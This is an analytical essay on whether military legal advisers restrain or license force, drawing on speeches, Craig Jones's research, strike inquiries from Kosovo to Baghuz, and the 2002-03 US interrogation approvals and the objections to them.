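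In *Airpower, Law and the Warfighter's Perspective*, a speech to a law school conference, Deptula (2023) praises lawyers but complains about caution. David Deptula, a retired air force lieutenant general, planned attacks for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq with a judge advocate in his planning cell. He remembers only one legal "no" in the campaign, which spared two monuments to Saddam Hussein in Baghdad. In the late 1990s he commanded the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, where he initially had to approve any use of force. He and his lawyer rewrote the rules of engagement so that the mission commander in the air could approve it and, after a hostile act by one Iraqi site, could attack any part of the air defence system. Deptula credits the change with eliminating the surface-to-air missiles in the area by the spring of 1999.

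Deptula's complaint concerns later wars. On the first night of the war in Afghanistan, in October 2001, he had aircraft ready to bomb a building where he believed the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, was meeting his staff. General Tommy Franks withheld approval after a lawyer advised that a neighbouring hut lay within the expected damage area. Deptula also criticises the early campaign against Islamic State, when American commanders would not accept any risk of civilian deaths and so did not attack the group's oil distribution for nearly fifteen months. He argues that the oil money paid for murders, and that fewer civilians would have died under a more forceful campaign.

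Deptula reasonably argues that commanders should count deaths away from the target. Sparing an oil convoy may protect its drivers but allow the group to kill other people later. But he estimates neither death toll, and he assumes that attacking the convoys earlier would have prevented the killings. He also states as fact that the drivers were lawful targets, which many lawyers would dispute. Even if the American interpretation of a military objective covers the truck, it may not cover the driver.

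By his account, lawyers did not impose the limits he dislikes. He says the lawyer in the Mullah Omar case did what she was supposed to do, and he blames Franks for the decision. He blames the White House and the regional command for the limits in the campaign against Islamic State. His testimony is therefore mainly about policies stricter than the law. He wants lawyers to explain the difference between policy and law to commanders, above all in a war with China. He expects such a war to involve at least 100,000 aim points and leave no time for reviews like those that sometimes took 45 to 50 days against Islamic State.

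Richardson and Deptula both spoke to audiences that included many lawyers, which may have softened what they said. Commanders who avoided or resented legal advice would also have been less likely to speak at such events.

### The case that lawyers license force

Deptula valued a lawyer who almost never refused him and helped widen his pilots' authority. Craig Jones gives a general account of such cases in *The war lawyers*, the doctoral thesis that preceded his 2020 book, using documents and over 50 interviews with lawyers and operators. He concludes that military lawyers use the laws of war to minimise violence, but also to enable, legitimise and sometimes extend it.

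In *Military lawyers told me how they must make split-second decisions*, an article about his interviews, Jones reports that commanders in the operations room sometimes looked to lawyers for something close to permission, or for moral support. One lawyer felt "more like a chaplain than a lawyer" because commanders came to him for absolution. Another regarded his support as a vital part of getting people to kill others in the name of the state. If these lawyers judged their commanders correctly, some strikes might not have gone ahead without legal approval, even though the commanders did not formally need it.

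Jones's article is not fully independent of Liddick's essay. It quotes one lawyer who calls himself the sole remaining impediment to a sentence of death, and another who calls himself the judge and the commander the jury and executioner, and both phrases also appear in the essay. Cohen cites Jones and Liddick together, so the accounts of the same pressures in all three works may come from one officer.

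The best evidence for the claim that lawyers extend force comes from Israel, from a stage long before any particular strike. In the magazine interview *Inside the Kill Chain* (Levin and Jones, 2024), Jones recounts what he learned from Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli army's international law branch. At the start of the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, Reisner concluded that Israel should treat its relationship with the Palestinians as one of war. Under peacetime rules, soldiers may kill only in exceptional circumstances and as a last resort, whereas in an armed conflict they may attack enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. Reisner told Jones that he came up with the term "armed conflict short of war" for the new situation one evening.

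This is Reisner's own recollection, and the Israeli government might have used just as much force under another label. But if his account is accurate, one lawyer's classification widened what soldiers could lawfully do in every later operation. *The War Lawyers* (2021), an announcement of Jones's book by ISRF, the foundation that gave him a fellowship, summarises a broader claim that legal ideas passing between Israel and the United States have expanded what both treat as a legitimate target.

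Jones has weaker evidence that lawyers make force look legitimate. He became interested in the subject during Israel's bombing of Gaza in 2008-09, when critics accused the army of war crimes. The army responded by publicising its lawyers' part in the operation, including their approval of every strike planned in advance. This suggests that Israeli officials expected the lawyers' approval to persuade someone, but it doesn't show that it did. In *The War Lawyers*, a review of the book in Society and Space, the political scientist Tracey Blasenheim objects that Jones gives "virtually no examples" of legitimation at work, and that most of the world still does not accept American and Israeli military action as legitimate. He adds that the law almost always enables force in Jones's account, although Jones says that it also constrains it.

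Blasenheim notices a hint in the book that the real audience for the legal process may be the people who pull the trigger, because it soothes their consciences. The example of the lawyer who felt like a chaplain fits this suggestion well. Major John Loscheider, an officer whom Cohen consulted, thinks the wider public also defers more readily to a tough decision if "the lawyer said it was ok". Researchers could test that with a survey experiment, by telling only some respondents that a lawyer had approved a strike.

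### Whether the same adviser can do both

If advisers mainly restrain commanders, legal review should make plans more cautious, and commanders who want to break the law can be expected to avoid the lawyer. If advisers mainly give commanders permission to act, commanders can be expected to seek them out, and legal approval should lead to strikes that would otherwise not have happened.

The number of formal objections does not show which of these readings is right, because a lawyer can prevent unlawful strikes without formally objecting. Planners who know a lawyer will check their targets may leave out doubtful ones, and a lawyer in the planning cell can raise a problem before anyone writes the target down. Deptula's single "no", in a campaign of around 40,000 aim points, could therefore reflect either licence or this kind of prevention.

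Comparing strikes with and without lawyers would be more useful, but it is hard to do fairly. Jones found that lawyers' involvement in time-sensitive strikes was extremely limited and sometimes non-existent, and he cites a Human Rights Watch study that found such strikes tend to cause more civilian casualties than planned ones. This is the result we would expect if lawyers restrain the use of force, but haste alone could also explain it. Lawyers' involvement also varies between units. Hurried strikes, for example, were a large part of Liddick's work.

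A better test would establish what a commander intended before hearing from the lawyer. Suppose, for simplicity, that a certain strike would be lawful with up to two expected civilian deaths, and that the staff expect two. One commander wrongly believes that the law forbids any civilian deaths and is about to cancel. Another is considering a larger bomb that would kill five. The same lawyer correctly tells both commanders that the limit is two. The first then goes ahead with the strike, and two people probably die as a result of the advice. The second uses the smaller bomb instead, which probably saves three lives.

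Both readings can therefore be true of one adviser, and even of one conversation. In the radio command post example, a lawyer who persuaded the commander to strike at midday would have reduced the expected deaths and also helped the strike go ahead. The overall effect depends on what commanders would do without advice. The lawyers who corrected officers' overly strict view of the law after Vietnam presumably made more force available. Accurate advice should reduce the use of force by commanders who care little about the law, if they ask for it and follow it.

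All this assumes that the lawyer knows where the legal limit is and reports it accurately. But Reisner helped to move the limit, and Liddick had to answer within seconds, on facts he could not be sure of. If pressure leads lawyers to approve strikes they have doubts about, they may permit some that the law forbids. The commander will not notice, because a lawyer who is certain and one who has merely failed to find a reason to object both say "no legal objection". Interviews are a poor way to find out how often this happens, because the lawyers would have to recognise the mistake and admit it, and the intelligence that could prove them wrong is usually still secret.

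## Strikes on record: advice heeded, misinformed or never sought

Official inquiries reveal mistaken approvals better than interviews do, because investigators can compare what the staff believed before a strike with what turned out to be true. But few inquiries set out to examine the legal adviser, and the adviser's part is often hard to reconstruct. Five cases between 1999 and 2019 still illustrate every main outcome. A command may change or cancel a strike because of legal advice. The lawyer may approve the strike, sometimes on wrong facts. The command may also strike without asking a lawyer, or a lawyer may object only afterward.

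### Kosovo: changed strikes and disputed approvals

In the spring of 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks to force Serbian troops and police out of Kosovo. Some of the lawyers involved later described their work at a conference, and *Targeting* (Montgomery, Dalton, Bothe and colleagues, 2002) gives an unusually detailed account of legal review during the campaign.

Tony Montgomery was the lawyer in the group at US European Command that reviewed every fixed target, nearly 2,000 of them. For most, he could call up photographs, a description of what the facility did, an analysis of what destroying it would achieve, and any concerns about damage nearby. He checked each target against the law and entered his conclusion in a spreadsheet as a permanent record.

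At first each staff finished its part of a target file and sent it to the next by email or fax. That could take a week, and Montgomery worried that legal oversight would get worse as the pace increased. The command then began nightly online meetings in which analysts, planners and lawyers from several headquarters looked at a target together and could settle a question in minutes.

The clearest cases of review changing a strike came from a simpler check. Every day the staff compared the strikes scheduled for the next two days, line by line, with the list of approved targets and the legal review. Usually everything matched. Occasionally a target still lacked approval at the right level, or a unit planned to use a bomb that would do more damage than the approval allowed. Some of these mismatches were typing errors. The staff then hurried the approval through, changed the bomb or cancelled the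 strike. Montgomery points out that a strike outside its approval would have broken the limits set by civilian leaders, but not necessarily the law of war, whose thresholds he calls "rather low".

Harvey Dalton, who spoke on behalf of the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gives an example in which the law itself mattered. Planners nominated a couple of two-lane wooden bridges over drainage ditches as targets. The bridges had no military value, and the Pentagon did not approve them. The advice worked as it should, but this is a weak test of legal advice because a commander loses very little by not striking such a bridge.

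Neither lawyer says how many targets changed because of legal advice. Montgomery writes that thousands of decisions to reduce casualties never made the news, but he does not say which were due to lawyers and which to politicians, who worried intensely about civilian deaths. The philosopher Henry Shue, who commented on the papers, took some comfort from the lawyers' testimony that proportionality had seriously influenced decisions, though this testimony came from people who had run the process.

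The legal advisers also approved a great many strikes, and other lawyers think some of those approvals were wrong. Bothe, a German professor of international law, argues that the bridges NATO destroyed over the Danube were probably not military objectives, because NATO had ruled out a ground war and the bridges led to no front that the Serbian army needed to supply. He concludes that the attackers probably knew how Serbia used the bridges but misunderstood the law. Yoram Dinstein disagreed at the same conference, arguing that an attacker may destroy a bridge to deny the enemy its use later. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia examined NATO's bombing campaign and recommended in 2000 that she open no investigation. Whoever is right about the bridges, a careful lawyer with accurate facts can approve an unlawful strike by misunderstanding the law,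 and a colleague with the same training will probably not notice.

The system Montgomery describes also covered only fixed targets. Decisions about tanks and other mobile targets mostly stayed with the air operations centre, where other lawyers advised the commander, instead of going up to European Command. The best-documented legal review of the war therefore covered the strikes that allowed the most time for review.

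### Right answers about the wrong building

On 7 May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms procurement agency but had the wrong location for it. A lawyer reviewing the target file could have answered every legal question correctly, because the agency was arguably a lawful target. Bothe thinks whoever selected the building probably failed in the duty to check the facts with due care.

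Israel's killing of Salah Shehadeh is a harder case, because several officers had noticed the danger. Shehadeh led the operational branch of Hamas in Gaza. On 22 July 2002 the Israeli air force dropped a one-tonne bomb on the house where he was staying. The bomb killed him, an assistant and 13 civilians, including his wife and 15-year-old daughter.

The government later agreed to an inquiry after human rights groups petitioned the Supreme Court for a criminal investigation. Shiri Krebs's *Don't Ask, Don't Tell* examines the inquiry's 112-page report of 2011 in detail. The army's chief lawyer, the Military Advocate General, had given a general opinion on targeted killing. It allowed an attack only if the target was directly involved in terrorism, the intelligence was solid, the aim was to prevent future attacks and not to punish past ones, no less lethal method was available, and the expected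 harm to civilians was proportionate. These conditions are sensible, but each depends on facts that the lawyer writing the opinion could not know. In Krebs's account of the meetings about this strike, the objections came from operational and intelligence officials, not lawyers.

On 19 July, air force officers told the Israel Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service, that the blast would badly damage the tin shacks beside the house and kill or wound at least several people in them. Photographs showed water tanks and satellite dishes on the shacks' roofs. The agency's deputy head decided to look for another plan. A regional head appealed to the director, who reversed the decision. The army's head of operations then recommended waiting until the shacks were empty, and the deputy chief of staff also objected. The chief of staff approved the strike. He assumed that a garage next door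 would be empty at night and considered the risk to a few bystanders proportionate to the attacks that Shehadeh was planning.

The warnings became weaker as the plan went up the hierarchy. Krebs reports that at one point someone presented a lack of information about people near the house as information that nobody was there. The defence minister, who was abroad, approved the operation after his military secretary briefed him by telephone. The secretary did not mention the alternatives, the danger to people in the shacks or the disagreement among senior officials.

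The commission concluded that the harm to civilians was disproportionate in hindsight but that nobody had committed a crime, because the decision-makers had expected much less harm. The commission blamed incomplete and inconsistent intelligence, according to *Salah Shehadeh-Special Investigatory Commission*, the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official summary of the findings. The security agency had spent a long time tracking Shehadeh but only a few days studying the neighbouring buildings.

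Krebs objects that this excuses the agencies too easily. If planners need to count only the civilians whose presence they have confirmed, they gain by not looking. She adds that the commission never properly considered whether Israel as a state had broken the rules on proportionality or precautions, even if no individual was guilty of a crime. Her objection is persuasive, because the air force had predicted deaths in the shacks and the shacks were occupied, even if its warning was "unclear".

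The commission recommended that the security services expand and institutionalise legal advice in their deliberations, and that they tell ministers their legal advisers' views when these bear on the decision. This suggests that in 2002 ministers could not count on hearing a lawyer's view. A lawyer at the last meeting who knew of the air force's estimate could have insisted that the duty to take precautions required another look at the shacks, but one who heard only the version that reached the minister would probably have approved the strike.

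### Kunduz, 2009 and 2015

On the night of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near the Afghan city of Kunduz, and the tankers got stuck on a sandbank in a river. Villagers came to take the fuel. Colonel Georg Klein, the commander of the nearby German base, ordered American jets to bomb the tankers. DW's *Kunduz airstrike* (2010) reports up to 142 people killed or injured, while The Local's *Klein tells inquiry he ordered Kunduz air strike in a rush* (2010) reports more than 140 deaths.

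Klein relied mainly on an Afghan informant, who said by telephone that only insurgents were at the river. The American pilots suggested flying low over the tankers first to scatter the crowd, but Klein refused. He had obtained the aircraft by declaring that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although none were near the sandbank. He gave the order at 1.50 a.m. The Local reports that he later told a parliamentary inquiry that the picture had been "clear" and that he was in a hurry because he did not know how long the jets would remain available. In the Bundestag transcript (2010), he asks the committee to consider how the situation had developed that spring and summer, and not just the one night.

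No lawyer appears to have taken part in the decision. A legal adviser would not have known who was on the sandbank either, but the usual questions about a report's source and supporting evidence would have pointed to the weakness in this one. Klein was also away from his normal headquarters. According to a Bundestag inquiry document (2011), he directed the strike from the cramped command post of another unit, Task Force 47, because its equipment was more modern. The document also records the view that the strike was militarily inappropriate because of what Klein knew about events on the sandbank.

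German federal prosecutors closed their investigation of Klein in 2010 after concluding that he believed only insurgents were present. Abdul Hanan, who had lost two sons in the strike, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the investigation had been ineffective, according to the judgment extracts in the ICRC's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany* (2021). The ECCHR, a legal group that supported the case, says in its statement *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility in the Kunduz airstrike* (2021) that the court held that Germany had a duty to investigate but had not breached it. The Left Party (Die Linke), then in opposition, dissented from the parliamentary inquiry. Its *Die Katastrophe von Kundus* (2011) called the strike a breach of international law and of NATO's rules of engagement, and complained that the army had disciplined nobody.

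The prosecutors' reasoning gives commanders an incentive to avoid legal advice. If a commander's guilt depends on what he believed, a lawyer who makes him doubt the informant also makes it harder for him to claim later that he had no doubts. Krebs sees the same problem in the Shehadeh inquiry. The incentive would be weaker if courts or military superiors treated the failure to consult an available adviser as a fault in itself.

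Six years later, in the same city, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing 42 people by MSF's count. Meier and Hill (2018), in *Targeting, the Law of War, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice*, retell the official findings. Afghan forces had asked for air support against a compound held by the Taliban. The coordinates they supplied led the crew to an open field, so the crew looked for a building that matched the description and settled on the hospital, about 400 metres from the real target. One crew member noticed that the real target also matched. After several attempts to clarify which building was meant, the crew went back to treating the hospital as the target and opened fire at 2.08 a.m. on 3 October 2015. MSF staff alerted American personnel at about 2.19, but the firing continued until about 2.38.

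Meier and Hill describe no legal advice before the strike. A lawyer asked whether the crew could attack a compound the Taliban were fighting from could well have said yes, and the crew would still have fired on the hospital. Comparing two sets of coordinates might have saved it. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, told reporters in November 2015 that the crew had taken off without the no-strike list, which included the hospital. A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the list, but nobody there noticed the match. That check needs no legal judgement, and a computer could do it faster than a lawyer.

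A judge advocate was involved after the strike, certifying that the investigation had followed army regulations. The investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but that the strike was not a war crime because the errors were unintentional. Sixteen service members received administrative punishments, and nobody faced trial. Meier and Hill, both army lawyers writing in a personal capacity, think a prosecution would probably have failed, because international criminal law does not usually punish honest errors of judgement. They cite Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in the mistaken belief that Russian troops were pursuing him. A tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge. Meier and Hill concede that the Kunduz investigators cited no authority for separating human error from a violation of the law. In 2017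 the army's Judge Advocate General issued guidance on how investigators should deal with that question.

### Baghuz: an objection after the strike

In March 2019 the last fighters of Islamic State and many of their relatives were trapped in a camp beside the Euphrates near Baghuz, in eastern Syria. *How the U.S. Hid an Airstrike That Killed Dozens of Civilians in Syria* (2021), by Dave Philipps and Eric Schmitt of the New York Times, describes an American strike there on 18 March. An F-15 dropped a 500-pound bomb on a crowd by the river, and then two 2,000-pound bombs fell on the survivors. A secret special operations unit had called in the strike. Staff at the air operations centre at Al Udeid saw it on live drone video but had not known it was coming.

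Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an air force lawyer at the centre, therefore could not give advice beforehand. Afterwards he ordered the aircrews to preserve their video and told his superiors that the strike was a possible war crime and required an independent investigation. He also approached the air force's criminal investigators, the Defense Department's inspector general and finally, in 2021, the Senate Armed Services Committee. The inspector general's office began an inquiry, but its report stalled, and all mention of the strike was removed.

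The special operations unit had justified the bombing as self-defence, saying that allied Syrian fighters were under attack, which let it avoid the ordinary review for planned strikes. An air force officer told Philipps and Schmitt that by late 2018 the unit was claiming self-defence for about 80 per cent of the strikes it called in. Troops fighting at close range have many real emergencies, so the figure does not prove abuse. But it does mean that an exception to ordinary review had become the usual procedure, and the unit that benefited from it also decided when it applied. Klein's false report of troops in contact had similarly brought him aircraft he might not otherwise have got.

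After the article appeared, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a review by General Michael Garrett, and the Pentagon released a summary in May 2022. Garrett found no violation of the law of war or the rules of engagement. In his view, the ground commander had acted to defend allied forces and tried to establish that no civilians were present, but relied on information that proved inaccurate. Garrett criticised the units involved for late and incomplete reporting but found no evidence that they had meant to conceal anything.

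The two accounts differ most on how many people died and who they were. The newspaper reported an early military estimate of about 70 dead. Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, told the reporters that the bombs had killed 80 people, including 16 fighters and four civilians, and that it could not tell whether the other 60 were fighters or civilians. Garrett counted 56 dead, 52 fighters and four civilians, and another 15 civilians wounded. He had access to classified records, but the department was reviewing its own conduct, and he categorized with confidence people whom Central Command had been unable to categorize a few months before.

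Korsak was right to report the strike even if Garrett's conclusions are correct. A lawyer who sees a possible violation has to report it before anyone knows whether it was one. Korsak's objection could not help the people at Baghuz, but it might have helped others if it had led the command to look promptly at how the unit was claiming self-defence. A high-level review came only after more than two years and a newspaper article.

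### Why the record makes lawyers look worse than they may be

When a commander abandons a planned strike on legal advice, there is no damage or loss of life to prompt an inquiry, so the public hears of such cases mainly by chance. In *Consent and advise* (Feldman and Blau, 2009), an article for the newspaper Haaretz, the former Israeli military lawyer Daniel Reisner recalls telling a senior officer that a proposal was illegal and that he would probably have to start legal proceedings if the officer went ahead. The officer gave up the plan. Reisner names neither the officer nor the target, and the public would not know of the case without the interview.

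The record has a selection problem because whether a case enters it depends on how the case turned out. Suppose that planners propose 100 strikes that would be unlawful as planned. A good legal adviser gets 90 of them changed or cancelled, and ten go ahead. If half of the ten lead to a public inquiry and only one of the 90 becomes known, the record will contain five failures and one success. A reader would conclude that the adviser fails five times out of six, when the true rate is one in ten. With a poor adviser who stops only half of the unlawful strikes, the record would contain about 25 failures and perhaps one success. Both records consist mostly of failures, so a reader can learn very little from the proportion about how good the adviser is.

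Inquiries miss many failures, which makes the number on record less informative. Investigators tend to look into strikes that kill many people at once or attract the press. According to Philipps and Schmitt, one air force investigator told Korsak that his office usually looked into civilian casualties only when there was potential for wide media attention or local outcry, or a risk that sensitive images would get out. A strike that kills two people in a remote village may never be recorded. The public record therefore exaggerates failures relative to successes, even though it omits many failures.

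Official approvals can also be misleading. Feldman and Blau report that Israeli military lawyers at first objected to attacking the graduates of a Hamas police course, who seemed to be civilians. Officers, especially those in military intelligence, pressed the lawyers for months until they gave way. In December 2008 the air force bombed the graduation ceremony and killed dozens of policemen. A record of only the final decision would show that the lawyers approved the strike, but the journalists' sources describe something closer to a failed objection.

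Better data would start when a target is nominated, not when someone complains about a strike. For each target, the command would record the original plan, the lawyer's advice, any later change in that advice, the final order and the result. It would also record whether a change was due to the law, the rules of engagement or a military reason, because otherwise lawyers would get credit for restraint imposed by politicians. Part of this record has long existed. Montgomery's spreadsheet held a legal conclusion for each target he reviewed. A researcher with a security clearance could count the changes and publish the totals without identifying a target. The Shehadeh commission recommended transcribing every discussion that leads to a decision on a targeted killing, which would also preserve objections that an adviser later dropped.

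To find mistaken approvals, investigators would have to examine a random sample of completed strikes, including those in self-defence, whether or not anyone had complained. A second lawyer could review each original file without knowing how the strike turned out. This would distinguish bad advice from sound advice that was followed by a bad outcome, and show how often two competent lawyers disagree about the same facts.

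Researchers could estimate what legal advice changes by comparing lawyers' shifts in an operations centre. If proposed strikes arrive more or less at random during the week, strict and lenient lawyers will receive similar proposals. Researchers could then compare how many strikes went ahead under each and how many civilians died. Economists use the same method to study the effects of strict and lenient judges. The comparison would miss plans that officers never propose because they expect the lawyer to object, since that caution would affect the proposals that strict and lenient lawyers on the same rota receive.

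## Detention and interrogation: legal approval and overruled objections

A lawyer in a strike cell may have minutes to judge a target from other people's reports, while one reviewing an interrogation plan usually has days or months and can read what the interrogators will do. If haste and missing facts were the main reasons for failures in targeting, legal review should work much better in detention. The American decisions of 2002 and 2003 are a good test because the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) reconstructs them almost day by day from more than 200,000 pages of documents and over 70 interviews.

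### The Beaver memo

In February 2002 President George W. Bush decided that the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war did not apply to the conflict with al-Qaeda, though he ordered the armed forces to treat detainees humanely as a matter of policy. That autumn, interrogators at the American base at Guantánamo Bay were getting little information from Mohammed al-Khatani, whom they suspected of having planned to join the 11 September hijackers. On 11 October the commander of the interrogation task force, Major General Michael Dunlavey, asked for permission to use 18 techniques in three categories. The first category was mostly yelling and deception. The second included stress positions, hoods, removal of clothing, darkness, 20-hour interrogations and the use of phobias such as a fear of dogs. The third included scenarios to convince a prisoner that he or his family would soon die, and a wet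 towel and dripping water to make him feel he was suffocating.

Many of these techniques came from courses that teach American troops to withstand captors who ignore the Geneva Conventions. The courses drew partly on methods that Chinese interrogators used in the Korean War to obtain false confessions.

Dunlavey attached a legal opinion by his staff judge advocate, Lieutenant Colonel Diane Beaver. She reasoned that the Geneva Conventions did not protect the prisoners, so the army's interrogation manual, which follows the conventions, did not bind the interrogators. In her view, the Convention against Torture's ban on cruel treatment short of torture restricted the United States no further than the Eighth Amendment, the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. She read that amendment as allowing force that someone could plausibly think necessary for a legitimate government purpose,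 if the interrogator did not act sadistically. She also concluded that interrogators would not violate the federal torture statute if nobody specifically intended severe pain or prolonged mental harm.

The opinion depends on Beaver's unchecked assumptions that interrogators would inflict no severe pain and that there was no evidence of lasting mental harm. She later told the committee that she had done no research on lasting mental harm. Nine days before the opinion, behavioural scientists at the base had warned that harm might emerge months or even years after the techniques ended.

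Beaver did notice that some techniques would be assault under the military's criminal code. She proposed that commanders give interrogators permission or immunity in advance. The Marine Corps replied that it knew of no authority that would let a commander do this. Beaver had found a legal obstacle and then looked for a way round it. This is the habit of working towards "yes" that troubled Liddick, although she had days to resist it rather than the seconds he had.

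Beaver did ask more senior lawyers for help, and she recommended a further legal and medical review before each use of the harsher techniques. She expected experts in Washington to examine her opinion and was "shocked" when it became the one the Pentagon relied on. She later suspected that other lawyers had avoided writing anything so that nobody could link them to the decision.

### The review that Haynes cut short

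Beaver's superiors at first did what she expected. General James Hill, the head of US Southern Command, was unsure about the third category and asked for lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department to review it. The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked the services for comments, and all replied by 7 November. The army's lawyers wrote that the death threats and simulated suffocation appeared to clearly violate the torture statute, and that several techniques in the second category would probably count as maltreatment under military law. The air force had "serious concerns", and the marines thought that several techniques arguably broke federal law. The navy's response was the mildest, asking for a more detailed review.

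The chairman's legal counsel, Captain Jane Dalton, considered Beaver's opinion "woefully inadequate" and began her own review. According to Dalton, the chairman, General Richard Myers, returned from a meeting and told her to stop. He said William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel, was worried that people would see the request and the services' analysis of it. It was the only time anyone had told her to stop analysing a request. Myers and Haynes did not remember the episode, but neither disputed her account.

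On 27 November Haynes sent Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld a one-page memo recommending the first two categories and, from the third, only grabbing, poking and light pushing. Haynes later cited only one written legal opinion in support, Beaver's. Rumsfeld signed on 2 December and added a note asking why interrogators could make prisoners stand for only four hours when he stood for eight to ten hours a day. The new interrogation of Khatani had already begun on 23 November.

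More than seven weeks passed between the request and the approval, enough time for lawyers in every service to identify the main legal problems. Haynes recalled that Pentagon leaders felt the decision was taking too long, but they did not risk losing a target by waiting. The review failed because the official in charge of it could end it and then recommend approval without answering the services' objections. Dalton also gave way, and told the committee that she and Myers were satisfied with the techniques Haynes put forward. She thought he was wrong to write that the whole third category might be legally available, but she did not tell Myers.

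### Alberto Mora's unsigned memo

The objection that did stop the techniques came from someone with no official responsibility for them. Alberto Mora, the navy's general counsel, was a civilian and not a judge advocate, but he oversaw the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, whose agents at Guantánamo had learned of the abuse. Mora's *Statement for the Record* (2004) recounts that the service's director came to him on 17 December 2002. The next day its chief psychologist, Michael Gelles, warned him about "force drift", the tendency of interrogators who rely on force to use more and more of it. For example, if they order a prisoner to stand and he lies down, they will probably need force to get him up again.

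Mora read Rumsfeld's approval and Beaver's opinion on 19 December and took his objections to Haynes the following afternoon. His main complaint was that the approval set no limit. It allowed interrogators to deprive a prisoner of light and sound, and Mora asked whether they could keep him in a completely dark cell for a month or longer, or exploit a phobia by putting him in a coffin. He also argued that techniques that fell short of torture separately might amount to it in combination. Haynes disagreed that any of this was torture but promised to consider the objections. Mora assumed that overworked officials had made a mistake, and left for a family holiday confident that they would correct it.

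On 6 January he learned that the abuse was continuing. He began to suspect a deliberate policy and looked for allies in the Pentagon. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, he delivered a draft memo to Haynes's office on 15 January. It described most of the second category of techniques and all of the third as at least cruel and unusual treatment, and at worst torture. He told Haynes that he would sign the memo that afternoon unless he heard that Rumsfeld was suspending the techniques. Haynes called later that day to say that Rumsfeld had suspended them.

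The threat to sign the memo probably mattered, because nearly four weeks of conversations had not produced a suspension. Several officials later forgot such conversations, but a signed memo from the navy's top lawyer would have made it hard to claim that nobody had warned them. But Hill recalled that Rumsfeld had telephoned him some days earlier to ask whether the interrogation should go on, so the secretary may already have been wavering.

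The suspension came 44 days after the approval. According to published accounts that the committee cites, interrogators had by then deprived Khatani of adequate sleep for weeks, stripped him, and made him wear a leash and perform dog tricks. After 15 January they used only first-category techniques on him. A late objection can do more good in detention than in targeting, because it can still spare the prisoner the next day's treatment, whereas Korsak objected after the strike at Baghuz had already happened.

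But Rumsfeld had suspended the techniques only at Guantánamo, and a copy of his approval had already reached Afghanistan. Nine days after the suspension, a staff judge advocate there produced a memo that recommended removing prisoners' clothing and discussed exploiting a fear of dogs. Similar rules then spread to Iraq, where the American commander authorised stress positions and the use of dogs in September 2003. Lawyers at Central Command objected, and he withdrew many of the techniques within a month, though his new policy was unclear about dogs. Major General George Fay, who investigated the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, concluded that Rumsfeld's approval of December 2002 had contributed to the use of aggressive techniques there.

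### The opinion that displaced the TJAGs

On the day he suspended the techniques, Rumsfeld ordered a working group of military and civilian lawyers to re-examine interrogation. By late January its members had drafted an analysis classifying the death threats and simulated suffocation as torture. They thought techniques in the second category could also become torture, depending on how interrogators used and combined them. But Haynes had asked the OLC for an opinion, and at his direction the group's leader, air force general counsel Mary Walker, told the members to treat that opinion as authoritative in place of their own analysis.

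John Yoo, a deputy in the OLC, signed the final version on 14 March 2003. It repeated the view in an August 2002 OLC opinion that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as that of a serious injury, such as organ failure. It added that the federal statutes against torture, assault and maiming did not apply to properly authorised military interrogations of enemy combatants in wartime, and that they would be unconstitutional if they did, because only the President could decide how to defeat the enemy. This view left military lawyers with almost no criminal law to apply.

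The most senior uniformed lawyers objected again, this time under their own names. Between 5 February and 3 March, Walker received memos from Jack Rives (deputy TJAG of the air force), Michael Lohr (TJAG of the navy), Thomas Romig (TJAG of the army) and Kevin Sandkuhler (the senior marine lawyer). The four lawyers pointed out that the OLC's draft ignored the military's own criminal code, under which several of the techniques were offences. They warned that American soldiers might be prosecuted at home or in foreign courts, that other countries might treat captured Americans in the same way, and that the techniques would damage discipline and public support.

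The working group could not accept these objections without contradicting the OLC. The group's draft report had a colour-coded chart that marked all 36 techniques green in the column for customary international law, because the OLC held that such law imposed no constraint. Dalton called the column "absolutely wrong legally" and asked for it to be deleted.

Still, the outcome was narrower than the drafts. The February and March drafts recommended waterboarding, with restrictions, but the final report of 4 April did not. On 16 April Rumsfeld expressly authorised 24 techniques, most of them from the army's manual, although one Pentagon official urged him to approve 35. The lawyers' objections presumably had some influence, since Haynes said that Rumsfeld knew of them.

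Rumsfeld's order also invited commanders to request more techniques for particular prisoners. In August he approved a plan for Mohamedou Ould Slahi that included sleep deprivation and loud sound, and a note on the request recorded that the general counsel's office considered it legal. In July, before Rumsfeld approved the plan, interrogators had already used loud music and made Slahi stand for hours, and a masked interrogator had described a dream about a coffin with Slahi's prisoner number on it. At one point they showed him a forged letter stating that his mother was in detention and might be sent to Guantánamo.

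Some of the lawyers who had objected did not know that the working group had finished its report. Mora learned of it nearly a year later from a televised congressional hearing. By then the OLC's new head, Jack Goldsmith, had told the Pentagon to stop relying on Yoo's opinion, which he did in December 2003. He withdrew the earlier opinion in June 2004. Like the military lawyers, he considered both legally flawed. The Pentagon had been bound by a wrong opinion for about nine months, and none of the lawyers in the working group had the power to correct it.

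### What Congress did

Congress acted only after photographs from Abu Ghraib became public in the spring of 2004. It passed the independence statutes that October and the Detainee Treatment Act in December 2005. The act forbids cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody anywhere, and it limits interrogators in Defense Department facilities to the techniques in the army's manual. Beaver's argument that the manual did not bind the interrogators would no longer work. In 2015 Congress extended the manual's limits to the CIA.

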